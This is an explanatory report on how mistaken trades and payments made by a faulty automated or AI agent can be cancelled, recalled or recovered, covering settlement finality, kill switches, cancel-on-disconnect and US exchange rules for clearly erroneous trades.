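# Undoing trades and payments after an automated error: cancellation, recall, chargeback and settlement finality

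## From order to final settlement: where a transaction can still be undone

Undoing a trade or payment means removing its effect after a person or program has ordered it. The need is acute after an automated error, such as a trading program buying shares at an absurd price or an AI agent with access to a company's bank account paying one invoice forty times. Switching off the software prevents further mistakes but does not undo earlier ones. For that, the owner must go to whoever has power over each transaction: a stock exchange, a bank, a card company, a court or, for some digital tokens, the issuer. All of them work within finality rules, which set the point after which a transfer is legally irrevocable.

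The options for undoing a mistaken transaction depend largely on how far it has got. A purchase or transfer passes through several stages, even though it looks like a single event on a screen, and a mistake that is easy to correct at one stage may be very hard to correct a few seconds later.

### A share purchase

Suppose a program sends its broker an order to buy 20 shares. The order is only an offer, and the buyer can withdraw it while it waits on the exchange for a matching sell order. When the two orders match, the trade is executed and becomes binding, although neither the shares nor the money have moved yet.

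A trade settles when the securities officially move to the buyer's account and the cash to the seller's, according to the SEC, the US securities regulator. *Understanding Settlement Cycles*, a guide from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, distinguishes the trade date, when the order executes, from the settlement date, when both sides must deliver. Since 28 May 2024, the standard interval between them in the United States has been one business day, so someone who sells on Monday has the money on Tuesday.

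Clearing takes place in between. CPMI's *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, the standard source of definitions, from a committee of central banks, describes clearing as transmitting, reconciling and sometimes confirming transactions before they settle. The National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC) clears nearly all US share trades between brokers. Exchanges send it their executed trades, and its systems check them. It then becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, according to the SEC's *SR NSCC 2026 006 Approval Notice* (2026). Lawyers call this step novation, in which two new contracts with the clearing house replace the one between the original buyer and seller. According to DTCC's *CNS*, a description of the service by NSCC's parent company, NSCC guarantees settlement once it has validated the trade, even if one side defaults.

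NSCC also nets each broker's purchases and sales of a given share into one position for the day. If the buyer's broker bought 20 shares for this customer and sold 500 of the same share for others, it delivers 480, and the mistaken purchase no longer has a delivery of its own. Persuading the original seller to forget the trade is not enough to undo it, because the buyer's side now owes its money to NSCC. Withholding payment or delivery does not end the obligation either, because NSCC keeps a failed position open, revalues it every day at the market price and nets it against new trades.

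On the settlement date, shares and cash change hands, commonly under an arrangement called delivery versus payment, in which each moves only if the other does. CPMI defines final settlement as an irrevocable and unconditional transfer and calls it "a legally defined moment". Whether a transfer is final therefore depends on the governing rules, not on the balance a customer sees on screen. Many countries have statutes that protect this finality even against a bankrupt participant's creditors.

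### A bank transfer and a blockchain transfer

A bank transfer has no matching stage, since the payer already knows whom to pay. It starts with a payment order, the customer's instruction to their bank. That bank instructs the next, and so on until the recipient's bank credits the recipient. On FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant-payment service, the whole process takes seconds. According to documentation from Increase, a payments company, FedNow checks the payment message and forwards it to the receiving bank, which has a few seconds to accept or reject it. The Federal Reserve then moves the money between the two banks' accounts, and both sides get confirmation.

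A payment order is harder to cancel once the bank has accepted it. Most US bank transfers between businesses fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have enacted. New York's version, published in the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025), lets a customer cancel an order if the notice gives the bank a reasonable opportunity to act before it accepts. After acceptance, the customer needs the bank's agreement unless a rule of the transfer system makes it unnecessary. If the bank has already sent its own order to another bank, it must get that order cancelled too, so each additional bank in the chain is another party whose cooperation matters.

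Whether a payer can stop a mistaken payment depends on how fast it moves. The federal rules in the eCFR's *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service* (2022) require a recipient's bank that accepts a FedNow payment to credit the recipient immediately. The bank may ask for more time before accepting if it has reasonable cause to think the recipient is not entitled to the money, but the payer cannot invoke this option. Payments through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the US network for payroll and bills, travel in batches and may carry a future date. A payer who notices an error at midday may therefore still be able to stop an ACH payment due the next day, while a FedNow payment would go through too quickly for anyone to intervene.

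A blockchain is a ledger of which many computers keep copies. To transfer coins, the holder signs an instruction with a secret cryptographic key and broadcasts it to the network, where it waits with other unrecorded instructions. One of the computers adds it to the next batch of transactions, called a block, and the rest adopt that block. Recording the transfer moves the coins, so there is no overnight gap as with shares, and there is no clearing house or receiving bank that could hold the transfer back. On Bitcoin, finality builds up gradually because every later block makes the earlier ones harder to rewrite. Patrick McKenzie writes in *Finality does not exist in payments* that many enthusiasts would put the likelihood of a reversal after an hour at practically zero.

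### Four things people call reversal

In one example, a company's shares trade at $20. Before regular trading hours, a faulty program bids $50 each for 20 of them, and a seller's order at $50 is already waiting. The buyer now owes $1,000 for shares worth $400. The error has cost $600, and the question for each remedy is what happens to that $600.

If the owner had noticed the error while the order was still waiting to be filled, they could have withdrawn it. There would have been no trade, so no seller could have objected to losing one.

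After a trade executes, the exchange may void it, which traders call cancellation or a trade bust. The buyer owes nothing, the seller keeps the 20 shares, and the seller's $600 windfall disappears. Bank transfer law has a similar rule. If a bank cancels an order that it had accepted, New York's statute nullifies the acceptance, and "no person has any right or obligation based on the acceptance". An exchange can void a trade even well after its normal settlement date. In July 2010, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* (2011), the New York Stock Exchange decided to nullify trades about six weeks old in which preferred shares that should have fetched around $800 had sold for around $80.

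A second transaction can recover some or all of the money without cancelling the purchase. If the seller agrees to buy the 20 shares back at $50, the buyer recovers the full $1,000, but the seller has no duty to agree, and on an anonymous exchange the buyer may never learn who the seller was. The buyer can instead sell the shares in the market at $20. This offsetting trade needs nobody's permission and protects the buyer if the price falls further, but it brings in only $400 and locks in the $600 loss. In banking, the counterpart is the recall, in which the sender's bank asks the recipient's bank to send back a completed transfer.

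Compensation leaves the trade in place. The buyer keeps shares worth $400, and whoever is responsible for the fault, perhaps the broker or the software supplier, pays the buyer $600 without involving the seller. Payments can work the same way. According to the Federal Reserve's *Commentary on Regulation J* (2022), when a consumer uses a statutory right to cancel a remittance, the bank may owe a refund even though it has no right to reverse the payment order it sent through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's wire system. If it does, the payment stays final and the bank has to absorb the refund or recover the money elsewhere.

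A bank or exchange that says "we cannot reverse it" has therefore usually addressed only some of the possible remedies. It may have no power to void the transaction, while a voluntary return or a claim for compensation is still possible.

### Why the rules protect finished transactions

Voiding the $1,000 trade takes back the seller's gain from the error, but it can also cause the seller a loss if they have already acted on the trade. Suppose the seller was a dealer who, minutes after selling 20 shares at $50, bought 20 more at $20 to restore the usual stock. If the exchange voids only the sale, the dealer is left with 20 surplus shares. If the price drops to $15 before the dealer learns of the cancellation, the dealer loses $100 on a position they did not choose to take. The same can happen to a lender who advanced money against a completed transfer, or to a later buyer of the asset. Undoing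 a transaction moves the loss to people who relied on it, and they are often no better placed than the original party to have prevented the error.

The economists Kahn and Roberds (2002) treat finality as the central service of a payment system. Strangers can trade along a chain of claims only if each knows when a payment has extinguished a debt, and finality rules determine in advance who takes the loss if someone in the chain defaults. In law, according to Geva's *Payment Finality and Discharge in Funds Transfers* (2008), final payment typically discharges the debt that the transfer was meant to pay. A supplier who releases goods against a final payment therefore gives up both the goods and the claim to payment for them.

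Clearing houses also need settlement to be final because each net position combines thousands of trades, and participants plan their cash around it. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* (2012) call for final settlement on the intended date of all obligations a clearing house has accepted, because delaying settlement until the next business day creates its own risks.

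The same concern appears when a payer sues to recover money paid by mistake. Gillette and Walt (2008), in *Uniformity and Diversity in Payment Systems*, note that a recipient may resist the claim if they took the money in good faith and gave something of value for it, or changed position in reliance on it. Timing can matter more than fairness, as in the old case *Restitution and Final Payment* uses of a bank teller who checked the customer's account just after handing over the cash. If the teller had checked just before, the bank could have kept its money, and the payee's defence to repaying it would have been irrelevant.

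Finality also protects errors and frauds. Kahn and Roberds describe the choice of how final to make a payment as a trade-off between the benefits of finality and this drawback, and different systems balance these differently. McKenzie denies that finality exists in the everyday sense and says professionals think of it as a probability that depends on the system, the facts, the parties and the law. Banks routinely return mistaken wires after a short call between operations staff and a written promise by the sender's side to cover any liability. Even bitcoin can be recovered. About $70 million worth moved in 2016, and part of it came back in 2022 because the US government pursued it.

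These examples are consistent with the CPMI's definition, because finality removes only the power to revoke the original transfer. The 2016 transfer is still on Bitcoin's ledger; the authorities gained control of coins and moved them in new transactions. A returned wire is likewise a second payment. After finality, recovering the money depends on persuasion, a legal claim against whoever holds it, or force, and McKenzie is right that these succeed often enough to be worth trying. Finality still makes a large difference to the person who made the error, who may have a right to stop the transfer beforehand but usually has to ask for the money back or sue afterwards.

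### Push and pull

Who initiates a payment predicts fairly well how hard it will be to get back. Either the payer or the payee can initiate an ACH payment, and *How ACH Works*, from Nacha, the network's rule-making body, distinguishes the two types by whether the initiating party pushes or pulls the money. In a push, or credit, the payer sends funds from its own account, as an employer does on payday. In a pull, or debit, the payee draws funds from the payer's account, as an insurer does to collect a monthly premium.

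A pull payment relies on the payee's claim that the account holder agreed to it. That claim may be false, so a network that allows pull payments needs a way to return the money, and payees and their banks accept when they join that they may have to return it. ACH rules require whoever initiates a debit to have the account holder's authorisation and to produce proof of it within ten days of a request. Card payments work on the same principle, and a chargeback takes the money back from the merchant through the card network. While a payment can be reversed in these ways, it resembles what CPMI calls a provisional transfer, which a party may still revoke by law or agreement.

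In a push payment, the payer's instruction is the authorisation. The recipient has asserted nothing and has usually promised nothing about returns, so once the banks have accepted the order, the payer needs their cooperation or the recipient's to recover the money. Wires and blockchain transfers are push payments. So are all payments on the two US instant-payment networks, FedNow and the privately run RTP, neither of which supports debits, according to Nacha's *Pay by Bank FAQs*. A payee on these networks can send a request for payment, but the payer must still send the money.

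The rule of thumb has exceptions, because statutes and network rules can grant or refuse a right whatever the direction of the payment. Cheques are pulls, but the person who wrote one can stop it only until the bank has made final payment. Gillette and Walt found that US law let credit-card users raise disputes about defective goods against the card issuer, but gave debit-card users no similar right. When an AI agent chooses whether to pay a shop by credit card, debit card or instant transfer, that choice also affects how much of the money its owner could later get back, though probably nobody has considered this.

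## First steps after an automated agent is halted

Whoever halts a faulty agent should first look for pending instructions, because stopping the program does not withdraw them. Its buy orders may still be open on an exchange, where any seller can accept them, and a supplier payment dated tomorrow will still leave the bank tomorrow. Even when CME, the Chicago futures exchange group, closes a firm's connection, orders already entered "will continue to work" unless the firm has arranged otherwise, according to CME Group's *Support from the CME Global Command Center (GCC)*. The agent's passwords and access keys also remain valid, so a second copy of the program could keep issuing instructions.

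A sensible order of work is:

1. Block new orders and payments at the broker, exchange or bank, and not only inside the agent.
2. Cancel resting orders and queued payments, starting with whatever will execute soonest.
3. Revoke the agent's credentials.
4. List what has executed, using the records of the exchanges and banks.
5. File claims, shortest deadline first.
6. Decide what to do with any unwanted position.

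It helps to have two people on this, because US stock exchanges generally require a cancellation request within 30 minutes of the trade, and time spent on step 1 counts toward that limit.

Blocking new orders can interfere with cancelling existing ones. CME's kill switch stops a firm's new orders, but CME Group's *Message Impact* shows that the switch also rejects the firm's requests to cancel a single order or check its status. Only broader requests, such as cancelling everything in a market segment, still get through. If the agent is still sending orders, blocking them is worth the loss of those functions. If it has already stopped, the firm does better to check and cancel its orders before blocking.

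Revoking the agent's credentials comes third because the owner may need them to cancel a payment. Under the New York statute on payment orders, a cancellation takes effect only if the customer verifies it through the security procedure agreed with the bank, or if the bank consents without that verification. If the agent's login is the only one set up for that procedure and the owner revokes it first, the payment may go out while the owner is still proving their identity.

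### Cancelling orders

The most direct tool is mass cancellation, which withdraws many orders at once. EDGX (2018), a US stock exchange, proposed "purge ports" that let a firm cancel all or some of its open orders across several connections with one message. An October 2023 exchange filing on govinfo, the US government's document service, describes a variant that lets a firm cancel by firm identifier, ticker symbol or side (buy or sell), but requires a separate message for each connection. Either way, someone has to know which connections and identifiers the agent used. According to Cboe's *US Equities FIX Port Attributes*, a firm can limit a purge port to a list of up to ten identifiers, and a purge then leaves orders under any other identifier in place.

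With cancel-on-disconnect, the exchange monitors the firm's connection and tries to cancel its orders if the connection drops, without needing a message from the firm. This helps with crashes and network failures, but not with an agent that is running normally and placing the wrong orders. CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect* explains that the function does not run after an orderly logout. An operator who shuts the agent down properly may therefore leave its orders in the market, including many that an abrupt disconnection would have cancelled. According to TMX's *Cancel on Disconnect*, the Toronto exchanges offer a setting that also covers orderly logouts.

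Some orders stay in place even after a cancel-on-disconnect function runs. CME and Toronto both leave orders that are good until cancelled or until a set date, which might execute days later when nobody is watching. Toronto also leaves orders for the closing auction, and Cboe's default setting cancels only orders in continuous trading. On the crypto exchange Deribit, orders sent without a special tag remain, according to Deribit's *cancel on disconnect*.

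*Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade association, FIA, notes that the function also applies to only one trading session at a time. Orders that the agent sent through a second session remain open. A customer who trades through a broker's systems may get no protection, because brokers typically cannot pass the cancellation on to the exchange and the customer has to contact the broker. A company that has given an AI agent access to an ordinary brokerage account should probably assume that it is in this position and keep the broker's telephone number to hand.

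Kraken, another crypto exchange, offers a timer called *cancel_all_orders_after*. The client starts a countdown of, say, 60 seconds and resets it every 15 to 30 seconds. If the resets stop, the exchange cancels every order in the account. Halting the agent would therefore clear its orders within a minute, provided that the agent itself was sending the resets and not a separate process that is still running.

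### Kill switches and the European rule

A kill switch cancels existing orders and blocks new ones. According to a Reuters report quoted by the campaign group Better Markets, the SEC's chair told US exchanges to offer kill switches after several software failures, including one that cost the broker Knight Capital $461 million.

CME Group's *Kill Switch* states that the switch cancels both day orders and the longer-lived orders that cancel-on-disconnect misses. It does not cancel mass quotes, the bulk buy and sell prices that market makers post, and it cannot cancel resting orders while a market is closed or in the last 30 seconds before it opens. It blocks new orders in less than a second, but the cancellations may take longer. According to Nasdaq's 2020 guide, its kill switch does not cancel orders already routed to other exchanges or certain late orders for Nasdaq's auctions. A firm active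 on all three of Nasdaq's stock markets has to trigger the switch separately on each.

In the European Union, Article 12 of Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders at every trading venue they are connected to, including those of their traders and clients. They must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Better Regulation's legal database entry, *Article 12 Kill functionality*, lists no changes to the text since January 2018.

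ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's securities regulator, allows a firm to use a mixture of switches and procedures instead of a single button, as long as one decision can withdraw all orders, or any subset, at once. When a supplier runs a firm's algorithms, ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) recommends a contract that lets the firm suspend trading without the supplier's consent. The briefing is not binding, but any company whose agent runs on someone else's servers would want the same clause.

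A trading venue must cancel a member's unexecuted orders on request if the member is technically unable to cancel them itself, under Article 18 of a companion regulation reproduced in the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017).

Article 12 covers unexecuted orders on trading venues. It gives the firm no power over executed trades and does not apply to bank payments. A retailer whose agent pays suppliers is not required to have a kill switch, and quite possibly doesn't have one.

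### Queued payments and live credentials

For payments, the owner usually has to go through the bank's list of scheduled transfers, including future-dated payments, standing orders and anything waiting for a second person's approval. The bank may already have accepted a payment marked "pending", so the owner should ask the bank about each one, giving its reference, amount and payee.

Pull payments need separate attention because they can continue after the agent is halted. If the agent signed up for a monthly software subscription with the company's card, the supplier will charge the card next month. The owner has to cancel the subscription and may also need to ask the card issuer to block further charges. The same problem arises if the agent gave a supplier permission to debit the company's bank account.

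To revoke the agent's credentials, the owner has to end any open sessions, which may stay open after a password change, and cancel its access keys, including any copies it passed to other programs. Toronto's system blocks a session only briefly after a disconnect and then reopens it, so an agent whose credentials still work could reconnect automatically and start trading again. Nobody can revoke the secret key to a blockchain address, so the owner has to move the remaining coins to an address with a new key. The owner should also tell the bank that the agent is no longer authorized to make payments, since that notice can affect who bears the cost of later ones.

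### Listing what has executed

The agent's own log is a poor basis for a list of trades because it may lack the last few. For example, if an order fills just as the connection drops, CME's system tries to cancel it but is too late, and the offline agent has no record of the trade.

Exchanges offer an independent report of a firm's executions, called a drop copy, as close to real time as possible. FIA recommends comparing it with the firm's own records, and firms can combine the reports from several sessions into one feed. A customer without a drop copy can ask the broker for the day's executions. Trades that appear in either record but not in the agent's log deserve attention first, because nobody has been managing them.

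For each transaction, the list should give:

- **Venue:** the exchange, bank, card network or blockchain, since this determines who can undo it.
- **Time:** the venue's own timestamp, with the time zone, because deadlines often run from it.
- **Counterparty:** the payee and its bank for a transfer. For an exchange trade the other side is usually anonymous, so the broker and trade number have to do.
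- **Amount:** for a trade, price and quantity separately, because an exchange judges an error by how far the price was from the reference price.
- **Settlement:** whether the transaction has settled and, if not, when it will.

If an order's status is unknown, it is safer to assume the order was executed until the venue confirms otherwise. Someone should also save the agent's instructions, spending limits and logs before anyone restarts or updates it. A later dispute may depend on whether the agent exceeded its delegated authority, and this is hard to prove once the settings have changed.

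### Which claim to file first

Each route needs its own evidence and has its own time limit.

| Route | Records needed | What limits the time |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange cancellation | Ticker, time, price, quantity, side, and why the trade was an obvious error | The exchange's filing window, often minutes |
| Bank cancellation or recall | Payment reference, amount, date, recipient's account, and proof of the mistake, such as a duplicated invoice | The bank's acceptance, then how soon the recipient moves the money |
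| Card dispute | Merchant, date, amount, order confirmation, correspondence, and the agent's permissions | Network rules and statutes, usually weeks or months |
| Issuer freeze | Transaction identifier, token, and both addresses | How soon the recipient moves or exchanges the tokens |
| Court claim | All of the above, plus contracts and the agent's logs | Usually years, but days or hours if the assets may disappear |

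The most urgent claim is the one that expires first, which may not be the largest. Suppose the agent overpaid by $600 for some shares and also made a mistaken card payment of $40,000. The right to ask the exchange to cancel the share trade may expire in half an hour, while the firm will almost certainly still be able to dispute the card payment next week. A ten-minute delay won't harm the card claim, but it could cost the firm the $600 on the shares.

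Practical deadlines count as well as legal ones. There may be no short legal deadline for asking for a mistaken wire back, but the chances of recovery fall sharply once the recipient has spent the money, so a large wire belongs near the top of the list. Size matters only for ordering claims that are equally urgent.

### Holding or selling while the exchange decides

Once a firm has asked an exchange to cancel a purchase, it does not know whether it will keep the shares. It can hold them and risk a fall in the price, or sell them and risk having sold shares it turns out not to own.

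In the earlier example, a program bought 20 shares at $50 when the market price was $20. Suppose the firm requests cancellation and, fearing a fall, immediately sells the shares at $20. The exchange then cancels the purchase, so the firm no longer owes the $1,000. Its sale still stands, because it was to a different buyer at a normal price. The firm is now short, which means it has sold 20 shares it does not have and must obtain them for delivery. If the price has risen to $26, buying them costs $520 and the firm loses $120 on its $400 sale, even though its cancellation request succeeded.

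The full set of results, depending on the price when the exchange rules, is as follows:

| Firm's choice | Price at the ruling | Purchase cancelled | Purchase stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | $26 | $0 | −$480 |
| Hold | $15 | $0 | −$700 |
| Sell at $20 | $26 | −$120 | −$600 |
| Sell at $20 | $15 | +$100 | −$600 |

A firm that holds the shares is exposed to the market price only if the purchase stands, while a firm that sells them is exposed only if the exchange cancels the purchase. The case for holding therefore strengthens as cancellation becomes more likely. A firm can also sell some of the shares. If the probability of cancellation is *p*, and later price moves are unpredictable and do not affect the ruling, selling a fraction 1 − *p* minimises the price risk. At a 75 percent probability, the firm would sell 5 of every 20 shares, which reduces the risk, measured by standard deviation,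 by only about 13 percent compared with holding them all.

These sums are small, but with 20,000 shares the $120 loss becomes $120,000. After the sudden US market crash of May 2010, trading firms told regulators they had worried that cancellations could leave them "inadvertently long or short", according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This was one of several concerns that day, and some firms stopped bidding altogether.

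An exchange can avoid the problem by adjusting the price instead of cancelling the trade. If the exchange had changed the purchase price to $22, the firm would still have had the shares it sold, and its total loss would have been $40. FIA prefers adjustment for this reason, though it accepts that exchanges must sometimes cancel trades.

Selling at once makes more sense when the request to cancel is weak, or when the position is so large that a further fall could ruin the firm. If options on the shares are available, the firm could instead buy puts, which give it the right to sell at a fixed price. If the exchange then cancelled the purchase, the firm would not be short, and it would lose at most what it paid for the options.

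Someone also has to watch for the exchange's ruling on the trades. Cboe's automatic messages about cancelled trades are off by default, so a firm's software may keep counting shares the firm no longer owns, and even sell them.

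## Asking a stock exchange to cancel erroneous trades

Whether a US stock exchange can cancel a mistaken trade depends largely on the time of day. Before 9:30 a.m. and after 4 p.m. Eastern Time, a broker can ask for cancellation if the trade price was far enough from the previous price. Between those hours, most executed trades now stand. Since October 2022, the exchanges have relied instead on price bands, which are moving upper and lower limits that keep a share from trading at extreme prices.

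Under exchange rules, a trade is "clearly erroneous" when it contains an obvious error in a term such as the price, the number of shares or the security. The Texas Stock Exchange's *Clearly Erroneous Execution Rules* (2026) describe its rules as harmonized with those of other U.S. exchanges, so the *Clearly Erroneous Rule* of IEX, one of the smaller exchanges, is a reasonable guide to all of them.

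### Filing a request

Only a member of the exchange, usually a broker, can request a review, and only of a trade that came from an order the member or its customer submitted by mistake. A company whose AI agent trades through a brokerage account therefore has to contact its broker and persuade it to file the request.

The exchange must receive a written request within 30 minutes of each trade's execution, even if nobody has noticed the error by then. If an agent buys shares every few minutes from 8:00 to 9:00 and its owner finds out at 9:05, only the purchases since 8:35 are still in time, and more will pass the deadline while the broker writes the email.

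Orders often execute on a different exchange from the one the broker sent them to, because the first exchange passes them on to another with a better price. In that case, the broker files its cancellation request with the first exchange, which generally has 30 minutes from receiving it to file with the exchange where the trade took place, up to a limit of 60 minutes after the trade. If a trade takes place at 8:00 and the first exchange receives the broker's request at 8:20, it has until 8:50 to file.

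If the request arrives in time and meets the guidelines, the exchange notifies the other side, generally within 30 minutes. A seller may go almost an hour without knowing that the sale might be cancelled, long enough to buy replacement shares. An officer of the exchange, or an employee it designates, reviews the trade. The reviewer can ask both sides for written information, and each side can ask to see what the other supplied.

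The official usually decides within 30 minutes of the request, and at the latest by the start of regular trading the next day. If the official finds a clear error, the trade is void and the exchange removes it from the consolidated tape, the public record of US share trades. Otherwise the trade stands. Under IEX's rule, the official cannot adjust the price instead, although FIA prefers that remedy.

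Either side can appeal within 30 minutes of hearing the result. The appeal goes to a panel of the exchange's chief regulatory officer, or a delegate, and representatives of two member firms with no ties to the parties. The panel generally rules the same day, and an appellant who loses pays $500. Neither side can appeal when several exchanges have ruled together on so many trades that the market needs an immediate final ruling. The parties can still take their dispute to arbitration after a final ruling.

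### How far off the price must be

The official compares the trade with a reference price, normally the last sale on any US market before the trade. To qualify for cancellation, a purchase price must be above the reference price, or a sale price below it, by at least the percentage in this table.

| Reference price or event | Regular hours, securities without price bands | Early and late sessions |
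|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25 and up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

Since 2022, the regular-hours column has applied only to the minority of securities without price bands, such as warrants, which give the holder a right to buy shares at a set price. For leveraged funds outside regular hours, the exchange multiplies the regular-hours percentage by the fund's leverage. A fund trading at $20 a share that aims for three times the daily return of an index therefore has a threshold of 30 percent.

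In the running example, a program paid $50 before regular hours for shares that had been trading at $20. The threshold for a $20 share at that time is 20 percent, which puts the cutoff at $24, so the purchase easily qualifies.

The last two rows cover an agent that makes errors in many securities at once. With five to nineteen securities, the threshold is 10 percent whatever the share price. Outside regular hours, that makes it easier to cancel a purchase of a $20 share and harder to cancel one of a $100 share. With twenty or more, the threshold rises to 30 percent, half the 60 percent that exchanges chose after the crash of May 2010. A purchase 25 percent above the market would therefore still stand. In these large events, the exchanges agree on a common period and reference time, then cancel every trade in the affected shares that was at least 30 percent away from the reference price, whether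 or not anyone complained.

Outside regular hours, officials can consider other circumstances if fewer than five securities are involved, including company news, system malfunctions and a recent halt in trading. They can also accept a late request, up to 60 minutes after the trade, if the price was off by more than three times the threshold. For a $20 share, that means a price above $32, so the purchase at $50 would be eligible. The official can still refuse, so a firm should plan around the 30-minute limit.

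The numerical test depends only on price, so it rarely helps with other mistakes. If an agent buys 20,000 shares instead of 20, or buys the wrong company, at ordinary market prices, the trades will probably stand even though the error is obvious. The owner will then have to sell the shares. A very large order may push the price past the threshold as it fills, but only the purchases made past the threshold qualify for cancellation.

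### From cancellation to prevention

The crash of May 2010 led exchanges to change how they cancel bad trades and how they prevent them. That September, the SEC approved amendments to the cancellation rules that were meant to "set forth clearer standards and curtail discretion", according to an SEC notice (2012). Exchanges also began to halt trading in individual shares after sharp price moves. In April 2011 they proposed replacing those halts with the Limit Up-Limit Down plan, according to a later SEC order (govinfo copy). The plan's price bands took effect in 2013.

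During regular hours, each share in the plan has a reference price based on its average price over the past five minutes, with price bands set a fixed percentage above and below it. For shares over $3, each band is usually 5 percent from the reference price for the largest companies and 10 percent for most others. Exchanges and other trading venues must have procedures to prevent trades outside the bands. If buyers are bidding at the upper band, or sellers are offering at the lower one, and this lasts 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share must pause trading in it.

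For nine years the bands and the old cancellation rule operated side by side. A $40 share in a smaller company could trade as high as $44 under its 10 percent bands. But the cancellation threshold for a $40 share in regular hours was 5 percent, so an exchange could void a purchase at $42 or more. Someone who sold at $43 therefore could not be sure of keeping a trade that the bands allowed. One commenter, quoted in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment*, wrote that this mismatch "contributes unnecessarily to uncertainty in the equity markets in volatile times".

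The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe BZX Exchange, Inc.; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2022) removed most of the overlap, and the other exchanges adopted nearly identical rules. In regular hours, an exchange can now review a trade only in these cases:

- The plan does not cover the security.
- No bands were available when the trade executed.
- A technical fault at the exchange let the trade execute outside the bands.
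- The trade took place after the listing exchange had halted or paused the share.
- The reference price was itself wrong, and the share was newly listed, had just gone through a corporate action such as a stock split, or had resumed trading after a pause without an auction.

If the reference price is wrong, the bands protect trades at the wrong price. Suppose a company sells new shares at $20 and a faulty first trade takes place at $60. The bands form around $60, so a later purchase at $58 falls inside them. The SEC order lets the exchange instead measure later trades against a price based on the share's theoretical value, such as the offering price.

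Apart from securities outside the plan, these exceptions cover failures in the market's own systems or prices, not traders' mistakes. The owner of a faulty agent might still benefit if the agent happened to trade while the bands were not operating.

Under a separate provision, the exchange must void all trades made over one or more days on badly wrong information about a share issue, except those that have reached their settlement date. Trades now settle one business day after they are made, so the exchange has very little time to act. The limit also rules out anything like the New York Stock Exchange's 2010 decision to nullify trades about six weeks old.

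### A $40 share at 8 a.m. and at 11 a.m.

Suppose an agent bids $50 at 8 a.m. for 1,000 shares of a large company that last sold for $40. No price bands apply at that hour, so the order can fill at any price up to $50. If it fills at $50, the loss is $10,000. That price is above the cancellation threshold of $44, which is 10 percent over the last sale, so a broker who files by 8:30 should be able to get the trade cancelled.

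If the request arrives at 8:31, the company probably bears the whole $10,000. The price was 25 percent too high, and a late request for a $40 share requires the price to be off by more than 30 percent. The exchange might still review the trade if $50 was above the share's highest price of the past year.

Because of the threshold, a slightly smaller error can end up losing more money. If the order had filled at $43.99, the loss would have been $3,990 and the trade would normally have stood, even with a prompt request. If it had filled at $44.00, the loss would have been $4,000, but all of it would have been recoverable.

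At 11 a.m. the same order is subject to a 5 percent price band. With the reference price at $40, the agent cannot pay more than $42 a share. The loss on 1,000 shares is at most $2,000, but the agent cannot recover any of it, because the exchange will not review a trade inside the bands. Before the 2022 change, a purchase at $42 would have just met the regular-hours threshold.

For the owner, price bands have a clear advantage over cancellation because they work without a request, a deadline or anyone watching. They limit how far off each trade's price can be, but they don't cap an agent's total losses. The bands follow the average price of recent trades, so a program that keeps buying can push them up along with the price. Each purchase would be within the bands when it was made, and all of them would stand.

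### Fixed rules or discretion

The main argument for narrow, objective rules is that the counterparty needs to know whether a trade will be cancelled. A dealer who sells at $41.50 at 11 a.m. and knows the sale will stand can safely buy replacement shares at once. The SEC cited this certainty as a main reason for the 2022 change. It relied on the exchange's own account of its experience in finding that the bands already prevent most erroneous trades.

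A broad right to cancel would also give the party in error a free option. Suppose an agent buys shares at a price *P*, and its owner may cancel at any time in the next 30 minutes. Let *S* be the value of a share when the owner has to decide. The owner will keep the trade if *S* is above *P* and cancel it otherwise. The payoff per share is max(*S* − *P*, 0), the same as that of a call option, which is a right to buy at a fixed price. Traders normally pay for that right, but here the seller would provide it for free.

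With a purchase at $44, the owner gains $2 a share if takeover news lifts the price to $46, and loses nothing if it stays at $40 and the trade is cancelled. The seller has no matching right, because only the side that submitted the mistaken order can file. The current rule makes this option to cancel less valuable because the deadline is short and, once a broker has filed, the review goes ahead unless both sides agree to withdraw the request. An owner therefore cannot file as a precaution and then withdraw alone if the price rises.

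The argument for discretion is that nobody can list every failure in advance. A version of NYSE Arca's *Rule 7.10-E. Clearly Erroneous Executions* that marks the 2022 changes shows one power that officials lost. Previously, if the exchange's systems malfunctioned, an officer could void the resulting trades without waiting for a request and, in extraordinary circumstances, could apply a lower threshold than usual. Cboe BZX removed its equivalent provision because it overlapped with the new exception for trades outside the bands. But the new exception is narrower. If an exchange fault filled orders 4 percent away from the market, inside a 5 percent band, an officer might once have voided the trades but apparently no longer could.

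The fixed rule seems the better choice during regular hours, because price bands, when they work, keep individual errors fairly small, and counterparties often hedge within seconds. The argument is weaker during hours when the bands are wide or absent, because errors can then be much larger. Officials have also kept most of their discretion during those hours.

### Overnight trading from December 2026

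Nasdaq and NYSE Arca, one of the New York Stock Exchange's sister exchanges, start overnight sessions on Sunday 6 December 2026, according to MarketWatch's *You will soon be able to trade stocks almost all day long* (2026). The new session runs from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., bringing total trading time to 23 hours a day, five days a week. Some private trading venues already operated at night, but no US exchange did.

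The clearly erroneous rule applies overnight on both NYSE Arca and Nasdaq. NYSE Arca reviews overnight trades on the same basis as trades in its early and late sessions, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2026). The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026) states that longer hours will not change clearly erroneous protections.

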